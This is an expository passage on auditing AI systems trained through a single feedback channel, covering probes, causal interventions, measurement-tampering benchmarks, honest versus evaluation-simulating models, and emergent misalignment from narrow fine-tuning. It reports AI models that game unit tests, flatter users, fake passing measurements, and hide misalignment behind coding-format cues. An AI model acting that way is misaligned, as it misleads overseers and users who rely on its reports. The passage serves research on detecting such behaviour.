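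True labels from a mechanic would not help much. A fixed controller with an on/off lamp has only two sets of activations, one for a lit lamp and one for a dark lamp, so a probe must give the same output for every machine with a lit lamp. With ordinary lamps, the best fault probe outputs "fault" whenever the lamp is lit. It is right about 94.5% of machines, compared with about 90% for always outputting "no fault". The same probe detects a lit lamp with 100% accuracy. Any internal state that varies with an on/off reading is a relabelling of that reading. Random noise inside the controller can blur this relabelling, but by the data-processing inequality it can't add information about the fault.

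A gauge leaves more room for differences, because a controller can treat some readings alike and others differently. Suppose a cracked bearing either cuts the gauge's power, so that it reads 0, or pushes the reading above 30. A controller with one internal state for both kinds of reading seems to group them because both indicate a cracked bearing. But it would form the same group if its makers had rewarded it for stopping whenever the gauge read 0 or above 30.

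Probes can mislead even when the two variables don't always occur together. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany a concept but aren't necessary for it. A researcher can expose such a probe by testing it on cases that have the feature without the concept. If the two always occur together, there are no such cases. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) deliberately altered several standard datasets to create this situation. In one, a set of bird photographs, every water bird appeared against water, and a classifier that used only the background could label all the training pictures correctly.

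Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a successful probe shows only that we can decode a concept from the activations. For example, if activations predict whether a language model will refuse a request, the model may still not represent refusal there, because earlier layers might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. They also discuss a method that recovers hidden concepts by comparing pairs of inputs. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them.

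Their analogy is a pair of iron filings, one magnetized and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. The auditor's equivalent of a magnet would be a second channel, such as a report that the lamp has stuck.

### Parts that might distinguish a fault from a lamp

Besides a state that comes on with the lamp, the auditor might look for other parts involved in reasoning about faults. For example, a controller that represents the fault could have a separate variable for how reliable the lamp is. It could then give less weight to a lit lamp when there was evidence that the lamp had stuck.

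Training on single glances at a lamp gives no reason for this variable to form. No input carries information about the lamp's reliability, so the variable would always have the same value and could be replaced by a fixed connection strength. Repeated readings could make the variable useful, but even to a controller that only predicts lamps. Suppose that 4% of lamps are stuck on, as in the previous section, and that mechanics repair every fault overnight while new faults appear at the usual rate. A stuck lamp is certain to be lit tomorrow, while a working lamp has only about a 10% chance. A controller that only predicts lamps would therefore do better if it kept track of which ones were stuck.

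How the controller uses the variable would be better evidence. But if its makers reward it for stopping whenever the lamp is lit, that reward doesn't require the variable to affect its shutdowns.

Another possibility is a stored fault rate that the controller combines with the lamp's error rates. Bayes' theorem takes a simple form if we use the logarithm of the odds:

log odds of a fault = log [π / (1 − π)] + log [P(X | fault) / P(X | no fault)].

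For an ordinary lamp that is lit, this is −2.20 + 2.89 = 0.69, which is a 67% chance of a fault. For a dark one, it is −2.20 − 2.25 = −4.45, or about 1%. A single unit in a network can produce both answers by computing

−4.45 + 5.14x,

where x is 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one.

An auditor who found these two numbers could not conclude that the controller had stored a fault rate of 10%, because the same numbers would be correct in a factory where half the lamps are lit and 34% of the machines are faulty. Training on the lamp-only reward also wouldn't favor these numbers, since any positive number for a lit lamp and any negative number for a dark one would work. For example, the controller could use −1 + 2x. As beliefs about this factory, the values of this formula would imply that about a third of all machines are faulty, but they may not be beliefs at all, because we can interpret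 the numbers in any controller that merely follows the lamp this way.

The evidence that a system stores a fault rate would be stronger if one internal variable held the rate, several decisions used it, and changing it altered all of them as Bayes' theorem requires. A program that only predicts lamps could have a similar variable for how often lamps are lit. The auditor would therefore need to check which rate the variable matched, but if he can observe only the lamps, he doesn't know the true fault rate either.

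Finally, several tasks might use the same state. If the controller also ordered spare bearings and scheduled repairs, training might lead it to use one state for all three jobs, since this takes fewer connections than three separate states. The shared state could still represent "lamp on" if the controller's makers judged all three jobs by the lamp. It would be more likely to represent the fault if some of the rewards depended on the fault, for example if the controller lost points when a machine broke down and no bearing was in stock. That penalty would be a second channel during training, alongside the lamp.

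### Directions that stay the same across contexts

Neuroscientists have a geometric test for what they call "abstract" representations. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. For each of the four combinations, we average the network's activations to get a vector μ. We then find the direction from circles to squares once for red shapes and once for blue ones:

u_red = μ(red square) − μ(red circle), u_blue = μ(blue square) − μ(blue circle).

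The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them:

α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

A score of 1 means the two directions are parallel, so the network encodes shape the same way for both colors. The score measures geometry, so a state can be abstract in this sense even if it represents only a reading.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, connect this score to probes. If a researcher trains a shape probe on red examples and tries it on blue ones, the error rate is approximately

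Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ),

where σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe's direction and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. For instance, if ‖u_blue‖ is four times σ, the error is about 2% when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5, and 50% when α is 0, which is no better than guessing.

Researchers have found abstract representations in several brain areas and species. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) offer an explanation in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*. They prove that a network trained on tasks that depend directly on certain hidden variables must represent those variables abstractly in its hidden layer whenever it reaches the best possible performance on the training objective. The proof covers a standard kind of network, and they extend it to deeper networks and to two broad families of units.

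We can't calculate the score for a controller whose only input is a lamp. The score compares two directions, and the controller's two sets of activations, with the lamp lit and unlit, give only one. We could get a second direction by also giving the controller the machine's age. If its makers reward it by the lamp, its task depends on the lamp, so we would expect the lamp directions for old and new machines to be parallel. They could also be parallel in a controller rewarded for stopping real faults. A high score would therefore show that the controller treats a lit lamp the same way on old and new machines, but not whether it represents the lamp itself or a fault.

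If the controller had a microphone, comparing its direction for a lit lamp with its direction for a rattle would be more informative. Parallel directions would suggest that the controller treats the two as signs of the same thing. But if its only task is to stop machines, both directions may just represent "stop". Giving the controller several tasks helps rule this out. If a fault calls for new bearings and an overheated motor calls for a fan, and both require a shutdown, then a state that distinguishes the fault from the overheating must represent more than "stop".

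The theory also doesn't guarantee high scores in practice. Yang and colleagues work out how the score changes during training in a simple linear network. Let ν be how strongly the data separate "red squares and blue circles" from "red circles and blue squares", compared with how strongly they separate squares from circles. If ν_x is this ratio for the inputs and ν_y is the ratio for the training labels, the final score is

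α = [1 − √(ν_x ν_y)] / [1 + √(ν_x ν_y)].

Labels that name the shape and the color make ν_y zero, so the score reaches 1 regardless of the inputs. If both ratios are 0.5, the score reaches only 0.33.

In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained, the score didn't rise steadily, and it leveled off well below 1. They also found that nonlinear steps weaken this kind of abstraction. Removing such steps improved both the score and the transfer of probes in two recent open models, DINOv3 and Gemma 4. A low score may therefore reflect where in the network the researcher measured it, so in the lamp controller's case it would be weak evidence that the state stands for the lamp.

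### Swapping internal states

A probe can detect information that the controller never uses. To find out what the controller does use, an auditor can change its activations and see how its behavior changes. In an *interchange intervention*, the auditor runs the controller with the lamp lit, copies part of its internal state, and pastes that part into a run with the lamp dark. If the controller now stops the machine, that part of the state can cause shutdowns.

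The auditor would use this method to tell apart the two controllers at the start of the section, but it doesn't help determine what a state means when the state depends only on an on/off lamp. "The lamp is on" and "a fault is likely" are true in exactly the same runs, and both lead to a shutdown, so pasting in the state from a lit run should stop the machine on either interpretation. The auditor could also write in a value halfway between lit and dark, which no lamp produces. The controller might or might not stop, but either result could be explained by a threshold for the lamp signal or by a threshold for the chance of a fault.

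Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, a network might be given four numbers, a, b, c and d, and asked whether "does a equal b?" and "does c equal d?" have the same answer. One algorithm answers each question and then compares the answers. For 1, 2, 2, 4, both answers are "no", so the result is "true". For 6, 6, 3, 3, both are "yes", so the result is also "true". If part of the network stores the answer for a and b, then copying that part's values from the second run into the first should change the result to "false".

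A network may spread this answer over many units, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rearranges the activations into new coordinates. They then look for coordinates that behave like the algorithm's steps when their values are swapped. If they find such coordinates, they call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, different inputs must produce different activations, and the network must be able to produce every output. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's steps, and set new activations that give the required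 output. Because the map can do this computation itself, a perfect match is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

One set of experiments included language models with random weights, which had never learned anything. The task was to work out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. When sufficiently flexible maps linked the models' internal states to the variables of an algorithm for the task, the models matched the algorithm in 100% of interventions. The smallest trained models in one family also matched it, although they couldn't do the task.

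Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem does not arise if the maps must be linear, as they are in most studies. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Researchers who allow more complex maps may find structure even in a network of random numbers, but strict limits may cause them to miss real structure. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how strict the limits should be. They did find that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on. As a partial solution, researchers could therefore report how complex a map the network needs before and after training.

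Restricting the map is a good way to avoid false matches, but it doesn't distinguish a representation of the fault from one of the lamp. Even the simplest map, which leaves the activations unchanged, matches the network to both "lamp on, so stop" and "lamp on, so a fault is likely, so stop". Sutter and colleagues mention an earlier finding that several algorithms can match the same network, and this is a particularly simple case.

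### Four datasets with more than one reading

Internal tests are more likely to work when the system receives information its overseers lack about the hidden variable. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying this. Each case pairs a text describing a situation with several yes/no readings meant to show whether some outcome occurred. Sometimes all the readings are positive even though the outcome did not occur, because something in the situation interfered with them.

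| Dataset | Outcome | Readings | Training cases | Trusted | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond stays in a simulated vault | Three checks of the vault | 25,000 | 20% | 8% |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | Three checks by an auditor | 3,825 | 11% | 13% |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten text | 5,313 | 25% | 2% |
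| Function correctness | A program is correct | Five to ten test results | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% |

The *trusted* cases are simple enough for people to be sure of the outcome, and every reading in them is right. The outcomes of the other, *untrusted* cases are unlabelled. When all the readings in an untrusted case are positive, it is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not. The aim is to tell these two apart without any labelled fake positives. Because the readings and the outcome always agree in the trusted cases, a classifier trained on them may learn to predict either one.

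Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the readings from the text. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They then tried several ways of turning each predictor into a detector of fake positives, including three kinds of probe:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones in which the readings disagree. The hope is that signs of failed interference will resemble signs of successful interference.
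- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, on the assumption that fake positives will look more out of place than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction in the activations that indicates whether all the readings are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted cases using what is left.

Each method's score is the probability that its detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and dirtiness probing scored 0.91. *Exclusion fine-tuning*, which retrains the model instead of adding a probe, scored 0.89.

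Such a detector needs a cutoff. Roger and colleagues chose theirs by treating the scores of the positive cases as a mixture of two normal curves, much as the inspector did with his pump readings. They aimed to let 5% of the fake positives through, and let through 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with the other. They warn that real data may have more than two clusters.

The other datasets were harder. Probing for evidence of tampering was the best method on the stories and beat the simple baselines on text properties. On function correctness, no method did better than the simplest baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close its methods came to probes trained on the true outcomes. It says that no method comes close on either the diamonds or the stories, but elsewhere says that some almost match those probes. The team's summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, says more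 cautiously that no method comes close to reliably matching the performance of training on the true outcomes.

### Why several readings help

Roger and colleagues remark that "a single boolean measurement is insufficient" for the differences they hope to use. One of these is that failed tampering may leave readings that contradict each other. For example, if someone tampers with only one of two cameras, the pictures may not match. A single yes/no reading can't contradict itself, so probing for evidence of tampering would have no examples to learn from.

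Real and fake positives also differ in why the readings agree. In a real positive they agree because the diamond is there, while in a fake one something else has to make them agree, so a model that predicts the readings may process the two cases differently inside. This difference again requires at least two things that can agree. Roger and colleagues add that a single measurement with many parts, such as a video, can be enough. A fake video has to reproduce how its parts normally fit together, just as a fault seen on camera has to alter many pixels consistently. They think this makes detection easier, but call that view "quite speculative".

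Unlike the lamp controller, their models also had information besides the measurements. The text describes what happened in the vault, so a model could in principle work out whether the diamond is there without relying on the checks. If a model received only the three results, all cases with three positive results would be identical inputs, whether or not the diamond was there, and no probe could separate real positives from fake ones.

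A model may have the information it needs to work out the outcome without using it to do so. Roger and colleagues tried to design tasks in which predicting the readings would require working out the outcome first, but they say there is no simple test for whether a model does this. On the function correctness task, a model might predict each test result by looking for mistakes in the lines of code that the test covers, without ever considering whether the program is correct. Such a model would be a complex kind of reading-follower, with nothing inside it that represents the correctness of the whole program.

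A good score also doesn't prove that a model has the intended structure. Roger and colleagues designed exclusion fine-tuning for models that compute a single "diamond" variable and use it to predict all the readings. But a simpler version, without a part of the training that their explanation relied on, scored 0.90, about the same as the full method. They concluded that their explanation was probably wrong for this dataset. They also replaced common words and symbols in the programs with arbitrary letters, and the models still predicted the readings almost as well, so the models seem to have relied mostly on patterns that didn't require their prior knowledge of code.

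### Training classifiers to disagree

A reviewer commenting on the team's summary page later called the benchmark useful but was disappointed that so few people had used it. The reviewer also doubted that anyone could build several robust readings for most of the important tasks we want AI systems to do.

One method that does use the benchmark needs no readings from the untrusted cases. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) starts from labelled data in which two concepts always agree, such as a bird's type and its background. These data can't show which concept the labels refer to, so the method trains two classifiers at once, both of which must fit the labelled cases. It also uses unlabelled cases, including some where the two concepts differ, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled cases where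 they already disagree most. If this works, one classifier learns the bird's type and the other learns the background. A few more labels, from cases where the classifiers disagree, are then enough to choose between them.

The user has to assume a minimum for how often the concepts differ in the unlabelled cases. Across six datasets, a version that assumed at least 10% did better than rival methods when the true figure was 10%. A version that assumed at least 50% was best when the true figure was 50% or more, but did badly when it was lower. Daniels and colleagues also report competitive results on the tampering benchmark, which they describe as an early application.

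The method cannot work on the lamp controller because the labelled data already contain its only two possible inputs, a lit lamp and a dark one. Any two classifiers that fit those labels will agree on every machine in the factory. If the controller had a camera that showed the damp in the wiring, some unlabelled pictures would show a lit lamp with damp behind it. One classifier could then learn to answer "yes" to those pictures and the other "no", and a mechanic could open a few of the machines to find out which classifier was right about the fault.

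## Auditing models trained on narrow data

Developers often adapt an AI model to a task by training it on one kind of example or rewarding it with one score. For instance, a company that wants correct programs may reward its coding model based only on whether its programs pass unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. An auditor may then want to know whether the model tries to write correct programs or programs that pass the tests.

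### When a score is the only channel

Suppose the model has to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A common mistake is to count every year divisible by four, which gives the right answer from 1901 to 2099 but the wrong one for 1900 and 2100. If the tests only cover years between 1950 and 2050, the model gets the same reward for this function as for a correct one. In the notation of the lamp example, Z is whether the program is correct and X is whether it passes the tests.

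Training like this is a single-channel case if correctness can affect what the model learns only through the test result. That condition fails if the company also rewards correctness in another way, for example by having engineers read some of the programs and mark down the bad ones, or if the model has already learned about correctness from other data. A small network trained from scratch on test results alone avoids both problems. A large language model doesn't avoid the second, because its developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. That text includes bug reports, textbooks and arguments about what programs ought to do.

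Training a model to give true answers can have the same structure. If human raters score the answers, truth affects the score only through what the raters accept.

Unlike the lamp controller, the coding model can read its own program while it works, in addition to receiving the reading. The text determines whether the program handles 1900 correctly, so the model could detect mistakes that the tests miss. Only its reward comes through a single channel, and that reward does not determine what the model does about any mistake it detects.

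### Honest answers and simulated verdicts

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or training a model to report what it knows even when its developers can't check. They worried that two kinds of model might give the same answers in training. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes them, a "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. Friedl and colleagues prefer the term *evaluation simulator*, since the judge could be a set of unit tests. If someone asks whether the mistaken leap-year function is correct, a direct translator that represents the problem with 1900 will answer "no". An evaluation simulator will answer "yes", because the function will pass the tests.

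Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it gives the value that the model considers most probable. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee follows one of their mistakes, his call is honest but false. A second referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct call. He is honest too, but he had the right information and rejected it because of his false belief about the linesmen.

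Their Theorem 4.1 concerns models that have neither problem. If what the model observes always determines the true answer, then in suitable environments a sufficiently capable model's best guess is always right, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The proof uses the earlier theorem that a nearly optimal agent must have a nearly accurate causal model. Once that causal model gives the true answer a probability above one half, the true answer is also the best guess. Theorem 4.1 requires the earlier theorem's conditions and also assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

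The lamp controller doesn't qualify, because even a perfect reasoner would be wrong about a third of the machines with lit lamps. A model judging the leap-year function could qualify, since it can read the whole program. This distinction matters for training because developers can't see a model's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. Where they know the truth, they can reward true answers, and a model gets the most reward by giving its best guess.

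If the evaluator makes mistakes, the reward may favor something other than honesty. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the model could work out from its inputs that the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Tests that never try 1900 produce such mistakes, because they pass every function that wrongly counts all years divisible by four as leap years. A model that predicts the tests' verdicts perfectly must therefore call those functions correct. Random errors need not have this effect. If the testing machine unpredictably reversed 5% of its verdicts, the true answer would still match the verdict 95% of the time.

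The theorem covers only agents that do as well as possible in training. A weaker model might stay honest because it never learned which mistakes the tests make.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator's best guess, which sets the reward, is always right during training but wrong in at least one situation outside it. If the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable on the training conditions, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

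The proof compares a goal that gives a point for the answer that is most probably true with a goal that gives a point for matching the evaluator. While the evaluator is always right, the same answers earn the most points under both goals, so an agent that pursues the second goal gets full marks in training. Outside training, the two goals sometimes favor different answers. For instance, the company might train the model with thorough tests that include 1900 and 2100 for every program about dates, and later ask it about programs whose tests leave those years out.

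### Whether real training is indifferent

The paper's abstract claims that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem is narrower because it also requires training to be indifferent. The paper calls a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. This condition depends partly on what the developers know, so even a method that always produced honest models would count as indifferent if they had no way of knowing that it did. The theorem also gives no probability, and would hold whether evaluation simulators appeared in half of all training runs or in one in a million.

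One reply is that real training favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. If judging whether a program is correct is simpler for the model than predicting whether it would pass these particular tests, training may favor a model that judges correctness. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models avoided some of the weak models' mistakes, and did so more successfully after extra training on related material.

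But the strong models also copied some of the mistakes, and simplicity can favor the wrong solution. Harris and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its user whether or not the user is right. Agreeing is a simple rule, and it earns a lot of reward if raters like it. For a coding model that can read the tests, satisfying them may be easier than working out what should happen in the cases they leave out. So developers who want to avoid the theorem's conclusion need to know that their training favors honesty in particular. To find out, they would have to look at cases where the honest answer and the evaluator's verdict differ.

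Harris and colleagues propose attaching a description of the evaluator to each training example, then telling the model after training that a better evaluator will judge it. This resembles telling the controller that its lamp has stuck. In one experiment, a model checked one-digit sums and earned some reward for agreeing with users who were wrong. Models given accurate descriptions accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models given none. However, the model learned to use the descriptions well in only six of the nine training runs.

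In the other experiment, models were trained on politically slanted articles. When asked to be unbiased, models trained with descriptions of each article's slant gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for models trained without them. The original model, before this training, did so 82.0% of the time, so the descriptions prevented only part of the decline.

### Concepts that a model already has

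*Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model. Because the model was already trained on a lot of text about correct programs, fine-tuning on test results may only lead it to rely on a concept of correctness it already has, as the apprentice did with cracked bearings, rather than build one from passes and failures.

A model that was pretrained and then trained on narrow data would already have learned the concepts "correct", "passes the tests" and "looks good to a reviewer" in pretraining, and all three might fit the rewards. The auditor therefore has less reason to ask whether the model could represent correctness, and more reason to ask which of its concepts the narrow training reinforced.

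An experiment on insecure code is evidence that training on narrow data can activate concepts a model already has. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The fine-tuned models sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

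How often models give misaligned answers depends on the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, 20% of replies to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of replies to 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives rates of roughly 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

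Betley's team also ran a control in which users asked for vulnerable code as teaching material for a security course. Models fine-tuned on these examples showed much less of the broad misalignment, although the code was nearly identical. If the effect came only from learning to write such code, both sets of examples should have produced it. The code itself could hardly have taught the original models to praise Nazis. The reason for the request evidently made a difference, which suggests that the models already distinguished between harming a user and helping a teacher.

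*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If so, this kind of training favors a general change over a narrow one that would fit the same data. A preference for simple functions might explain this, if one change to the model's general conduct is simpler than a special rule for code. The same tendency could help a company whose tests are accurate, by leading its model to learn a general concept of correctness, but it could also let bad examples affect behavior far beyond what they cover.

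### Looking for the existing concept

Several teams have looked inside the models for what fine-tuning changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning with *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into many separate features that people can try to interpret. They found several "misaligned persona" features. One of these, for a toxic persona, controlled the misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it.

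Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the method to four openly available models. By strengthening single features, they made as many as 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned, and they could also bring misaligned models back to nearly normal rates of misalignment. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the models learned the features in pretraining. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Whether narrow data brings out a concept therefore seems to depend on the data's form as well as its content.

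Nadaf looked for the structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects lay in overlapping sets of directions. They scored 0.51 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap, while random sets of the same size would score about 0.0008.

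When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something already in the model, but weaker evidence about where it came from, because Nadaf started with a model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the broad misalignment from that behavior. All the results come from this one model.

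### Doubts about a single concept of harm

Later results make it less clear what the insecure-code experiment shows. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while the control, the teaching version, was if anything worse, at 4.5% to 8.0%. In the first training step, insecure code did push the model toward misaligned answers more than the teaching version did on 69% of question groups. But the difference was small, and ordinary chat data pushed the model that way more strongly than insecure code did.

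Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), some of them from the original team, re-examined the teaching control in *Conditional misalignment*. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples did become misaligned when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The stated reason had not prevented the misalignment, only made it depend on a cue.

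Data with nothing malicious in it can have a similar effect. McCormick fine-tuned models on unusual tastes and found that 5.9% of coherent answers (54 of 918) were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% (47 of 1,039) after training on scatological ones. For comparison, he cites a rate of 4.0% from another team's experiment with insecure code. A model might therefore become misaligned because its training data are odd, even if they contain no evidence of bad intentions.

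Some findings may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this apparent effect came from differences in response length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Li and colleagues argue that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. For each of 822 questions, they measured how close the original model's activations were to its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were closer to those prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. The researchers found no consistent pattern when they instead told models to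 be evil. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

They also tested whether different harmful datasets push a model in the same internal direction. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from a model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

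These results aren't a pure single-channel case, since a model can't generalize from code to medical advice without having learned something about both. But they are evidence against the idea that narrow data activate a single concept of "evil" that governs everything the model does. An auditor of a coding model should be just as cautious about assuming a single concept of "correctness". The model may apply its concept of correctness only to familiar kinds of program, and the narrow data may have strengthened several related concepts together.

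### How a clean result can mislead

A model may also behave well in an audit but badly in conditions the audit left out. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual questions both plainly and with an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, coding template |
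|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes. A fifth were for fish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry.

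Retraining can hide a problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's good behavior. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 harmless examples, models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled a coding task. An auditor should therefore include questions in the format of the narrow data, and shouldn't assume a clean result holds for formats the audit didn't try.

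A single overall score can also hide differences between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates often behaved badly in quite different ways. The usual scoring can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. For a coding model, this is a reason to report separate numbers for crashes, wrong outputs and programs that exploit the tests.

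### Traces that narrow data leave behind

If an auditor doesn't know how developers trained a model, its activations may help reveal what it was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through models before and after narrow fine-tuning. For each of the first five word-pieces, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations across the samples. These differences reflected the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. When they added one of the differences back to the activations of a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about stocks and returns.

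They then gave the differences to another AI system, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. This system could also send up to five prompts to each model and its original version. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models. A system that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces appear to be a kind of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example shared a subject, so a model could do better on all of them by constantly representing that subject. When Minder and colleagues removed the trace, three models they tested did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text. Mixing in a tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data weakened the traces a lot. With equal amounts of each, the AI system could on average identify no more than the general subject, but some models also learned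 less well what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Broad training on conversations left little or no trace.

This gives an auditor a way to recover part of a missing training history, which matters if what a state represents depends on how the system acquired it. But a trace mostly reveals the subject of the training data. If the coding model's activations pointed to dates, functions and tests, the model could have learned to write correct programs or just to pass tests. Finding no trace wouldn't be evidence of broad training, because the developers might have mixed other text into the narrow data.

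### A worked example with unit tests

Suppose an auditor receives the company's coding model, which can read the tests for each task, and gives it 1,000 new tasks with tests of the usual kind. It passes 900. The auditor can conclude that the model passes about 90% of such tasks, give or take 2 points. He can't conclude that 90% of the programs are correct, or that the model was trying to make them correct. Write C for the hypothesis that it aims at correct programs and T for the hypothesis that it aims at passing. Then

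P(C | result) / P(T | result) = [P(C) / P(T)] × [P(result | C) / P(result | T)].

If both hypotheses predict a pass rate of 90%, the last factor is 1. The auditor should be as unsure about the model's aim as before, and another 10,000 tasks of the same kind wouldn't change that.

His first extra channel could be a set of trusted labels. Engineers examine 100 of the programs that passed, chosen at random, and find that 8 are wrong. They also examine 50 of the programs that failed, and find that 10 are correct and had failed because of faults in the tests. The estimated share of correct programs is then

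0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.848.

About 15.2% of all programs are wrong, and 7.2% (0.9 × 0.08) are wrong but pass. The tests therefore pass nearly half of the wrong programs (0.072 / 0.152 = 0.47). The company couldn't have learned this from the tests alone. It still doesn't know why the model wrote the wrong programs. They could be honest mistakes, or the model may have stopped work as soon as its programs passed the tests.

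A second set of tests could supplement the engineers, who are slow and expensive. Another team should write it from the task descriptions without seeing the first set, because two sets that both omit 1900 will agree on the same wrong result. With three sets, the company could in principle estimate all the error rates without any labels, as the inspector could with three lamps. But this requires the three sets to make independent errors, and difficult programs are likely to cause errors in all three, so the company would still need some trusted labels.

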